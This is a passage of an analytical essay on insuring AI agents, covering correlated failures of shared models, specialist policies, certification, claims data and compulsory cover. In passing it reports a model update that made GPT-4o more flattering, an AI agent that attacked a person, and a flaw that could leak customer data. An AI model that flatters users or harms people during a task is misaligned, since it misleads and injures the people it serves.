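The failures of real AI agents are somewhere between fully independent and fully shared, but even a small chance of a shared failure makes total losses much more variable. Suppose each firm has a 0.9% chance of a failure of its own and a 0.1% chance of a failure that hits every firm at once. The expected loss is still $10 million, but the standard deviation is about $32 million, ten times the figure for independent failures. Xu and colleagues give the general rule. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average loss per customer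 shrinks towards q(1 − q)d², where q is the chance of the shared failure and d is how much it adds to the average loss. That limit is zero only if there is no shared failure.

An insurer that priced AI agents like employees would assume that 1,000 agents at 1,000 firms make mistakes independently. That is a fair assumption about people, but copies of the same model might all start misreading invoices on the same morning, because the developer can update them all overnight.

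According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply over 80% of the models that businesses build on. A change to one model can therefore affect many businesses at once. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more flattering for everyone who used it, then withdrew the update a week later. A fault in a popular application can also affect many businesses. Researchers found a flaw that could have leaked customer data from every AI agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform. A single appeal court ruling can also raise the expected cost of claims for thousands of firms, even if every AI agent works perfectly.

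The simultaneous case may be too pessimistic. Most application developers keep a backup model from another provider, and each provider offers several models that fail in different ways. Researchers have shown that some attacks could affect nearly all AI agents, but so far none has caused a major loss. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* rates today's accumulation risk as low or manageable, though it predicts this will change quickly.

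The risk of a shared model failing is easier to see under the product category, since the vendor's insurer knows that one product has 1,000 customers. The customers' own insurers won't know unless they ask each applicant which model its AI agent runs on. An insurer that did ask could cap the total cover it sells for any one model. For now, most insurers rely on low limits and on exclusions for failures of a shared model.

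### What specialist insurers sell

Insurers usually quote commercial premiums case by case, so they advertise coverage limits but seldom prices. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts the highest limit for a standalone AI policy at $50 million and describes these policies as expensive and often narrow. The policies differ mainly in what triggers a payment.

Some policies pay when an AI system harms someone other than the policyholder. Armilla AI (2026) advertises a liability policy that covers autonomous agents, with limits of up to $25 million per organisation, backed by Lloyd's. Atrium, one of the insurers behind Testudo's generative AI liability policy, gives its limit as $9.25 million.

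Armilla and the insurer Chaucer also offer a package with at least $25 million of AI cover alongside $10 million of cyber cover. The cyber policy covers breaches and outages, and Armilla's policy covers errors and AI agent actions when there was no cyber event. The two companies agree beforehand how to split a loss. The package addresses the gap between policies that incident C could fall into. It probably doesn't help with incident A, because a liability policy may well not treat the price of unwanted goods as a loss.

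Munich Re, a large reinsurer, says it wrote its first AI policy in 2018, for a model that detected fraud. Its aiSure cover is a performance guarantee. A version sold with the insurer Mosaic offers up to 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars, according to *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* (Mixides, 2026). It pays when a system misses an accuracy target agreed in advance, according to The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*.

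Cover tied to an accuracy target suits a fraud detector, which makes many small errors. Munich Re describes the cover as suited to frequent, low-cost errors. In the worked example, an AI agent that causes four losses in 200,000 actions gets 99.998% of them right, so it would probably beat any accuracy target while causing $80,000 in losses a year.

AXA XL sells an addition to its cyber policy for companies that build their own generative AI models. It covers poisoned training data, infringement of usage rights and breaches of regulations. It doesn't cover risks from chatbots such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, according to Insurance Post's *Axa XL extends cyber cover to internal GenAI risks*. A distributor that bought its AI agent from a vendor would have little use for this cover.

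Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, announced $10 million in funding in October 2026, as Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026) reports. It wants to monitor all of a company's AI agents, block bad actions before they happen and put its own money behind the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). If this works, Harbor could count the actions it insures and would know which models its customers share, but it would also become another system that they all depend on.

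### What a certificate tests

AIUC sells insurance, audits and certification together, all based on its own standard, AIUC-1 (Fortune, 2025). To be certified, an AI agent must reach set scores in tests that outside evaluators repeat every quarter. AIUC also revises the standard quarterly.

The other standards are less specific than AIUC-1. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, doesn't mention hallucination (a model making things up), while AIUC-1 requires particular safeguards against it. NIST's risk framework recommends such safeguards but is voluntary. STAR for AI, from the Cloud Security Alliance, has detailed controls but concentrates on cybersecurity. This comparison comes from *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which discloses that its lead author works for AIUC.

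AIUC has a mixed incentive because it earns more by certifying more products but, unlike an ordinary auditor, also pays when a product it insures fails. Some people in the industry think warnings about unpriced AI risk are overblown and meant to sell new products, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*.

AIUC-1 test scores are more useful for pricing than the certificate, because a pass doesn't give the underwriter a failure rate. AIUC-1 also has no controls for the companies that supply the model or the cloud servers. A thousand certified AI agents could all depend on the same model, so certification does little to limit accumulation.

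### Security controls and missing claims data

Cyber insurers normally ask whether a company uses two-step logins, installs security patches and scans for malicious activity. Erin Kenneally, chief executive of DLTASKOP, checked whether such controls would have helped in 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026. She found that no standard control applied in 329 of them, or 92%, according to *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026). The controls would have partly helped in the other 28 but would not have fully prevented any.

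Her company aims to sell underwriters better evidence, so she benefits from this finding. Public databases are also more likely to include incidents that make the news, such as harmful chatbot answers, than mistaken orders that companies keep quiet about, so the 92% is a poor estimate for purchasing software. But her explanation fits the distributor well. These controls check who is logging in and whether the software is sound, and the AI agent had valid credentials in all three incidents. A discount for two-step logins would have lowered the distributor's premium without reducing its losses, while least privilege and a hard cap would have prevented most of the damage.

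Past claims would normally show which controls deserve a discount, but Xu and colleagues note that there is no history of settled AI agent claims yet. Testudo's founder told Insurance Times that other insurers had called this an impossible market for lack of data, and that his company had the data. Reinsurance News describes that data as information on lawsuits, regulation and incidents. Lawsuits are a reasonable guide to what liability claims cost, but they leave out many losses. Incident B would probably never appear in lawsuit records, because the distributor lost its own money and might have nobody to sue.

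Waiting for claims won't fully solve the problem, because they can take a year or more to inform prices. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. An insurer's customers will therefore have moved to a different model by the time it learns how often last year's failed.

Insurers have priced new technology with little data before. Early nuclear insurers expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government report at the time estimated one in 20,000. The insurers' estimate turned out to be the right order of magnitude. They inspected the plants closely. However, there were few reactors, and they changed slowly.

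Sharing claims data would also help. In the mid-1980s, after malpractice premiums rose, insurers and American anaesthetists began pooling confidential claims to work out what was going wrong. Doctors who adopted the resulting practices had their premiums cut by 15% to 25%, and anaesthesia deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Insurers of new risks often keep their data private, hoping to price better than their rivals. This makes less sense for AI agents, because the data go out of date quickly.

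### Should insurance be compulsory?

Weil and colleagues recommend compulsory insurance for certain AI applications and strict liability for some AI harms. The main argument for compulsory insurance is that a right to sue is worthless against a company with no money. Drivers have to buy insurance for the same reason. A small company can deploy an AI agent that handles thousands of strangers' records, and if the records leak, the company may close without compensating the people affected.

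A mandate might also make the market work better by keeping careful companies in it. If insurance is optional and insurers can't tell careful companies from careless ones, they have to charge both the same. The careful companies find this expensive and leave, which raises the price for everyone else.

Supporters also hope that insurers would make AI agents safer. American states required workers' compensation insurance in the early 1900s, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, though machines and working practices were improving anyway. The evidence from cyber insurance is weaker. In a survey of German businesses, losses at insured companies rose about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy, but companies that buy insurance may already be more careful. Scholars generally doubt that cyber insurers do much to improve security. Insurance against crime can also encourage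 criminals, because they know the victim can pay.

The practical objections are more serious. If the law required cover that insurers can't yet price, insurers could charge far too much or refuse to sell it, and in effect decide which companies may use AI agents. They could also sell cheap policies that satisfied the law but excluded so much that they paid almost nothing, so the law would have to specify minimum terms. It would also have to define "AI agent" in a way that companies couldn't easily avoid. And the anonymous operator whose AI agent attacked Scott Shambaugh would be very unlikely to have bought a policy.

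Compulsory liability insurance also pays only when somebody is liable, which is far from certain in incident C because the customers' losses are purely financial. A mandate without a change in liability law might therefore cost deployers a lot and give victims very little. That is a good reason to combine the two, as Weil and colleagues do.

Requiring every deployer to buy cover would increase insurers' accumulation risk by adding thousands of customers who depend on the same few models. It makes more sense to start with vendors that hold payment credentials or personal data for many customers, since they can do the most harm to outsiders and there are fewer of them to check.

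Insurance for the largest losses could follow the system used for American nuclear power. Private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident's cost, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government comes after that. For AI agents, the few companies behind most models would pay into the middle layer, so they would bear much of the cost when one model fails at a thousand firms.
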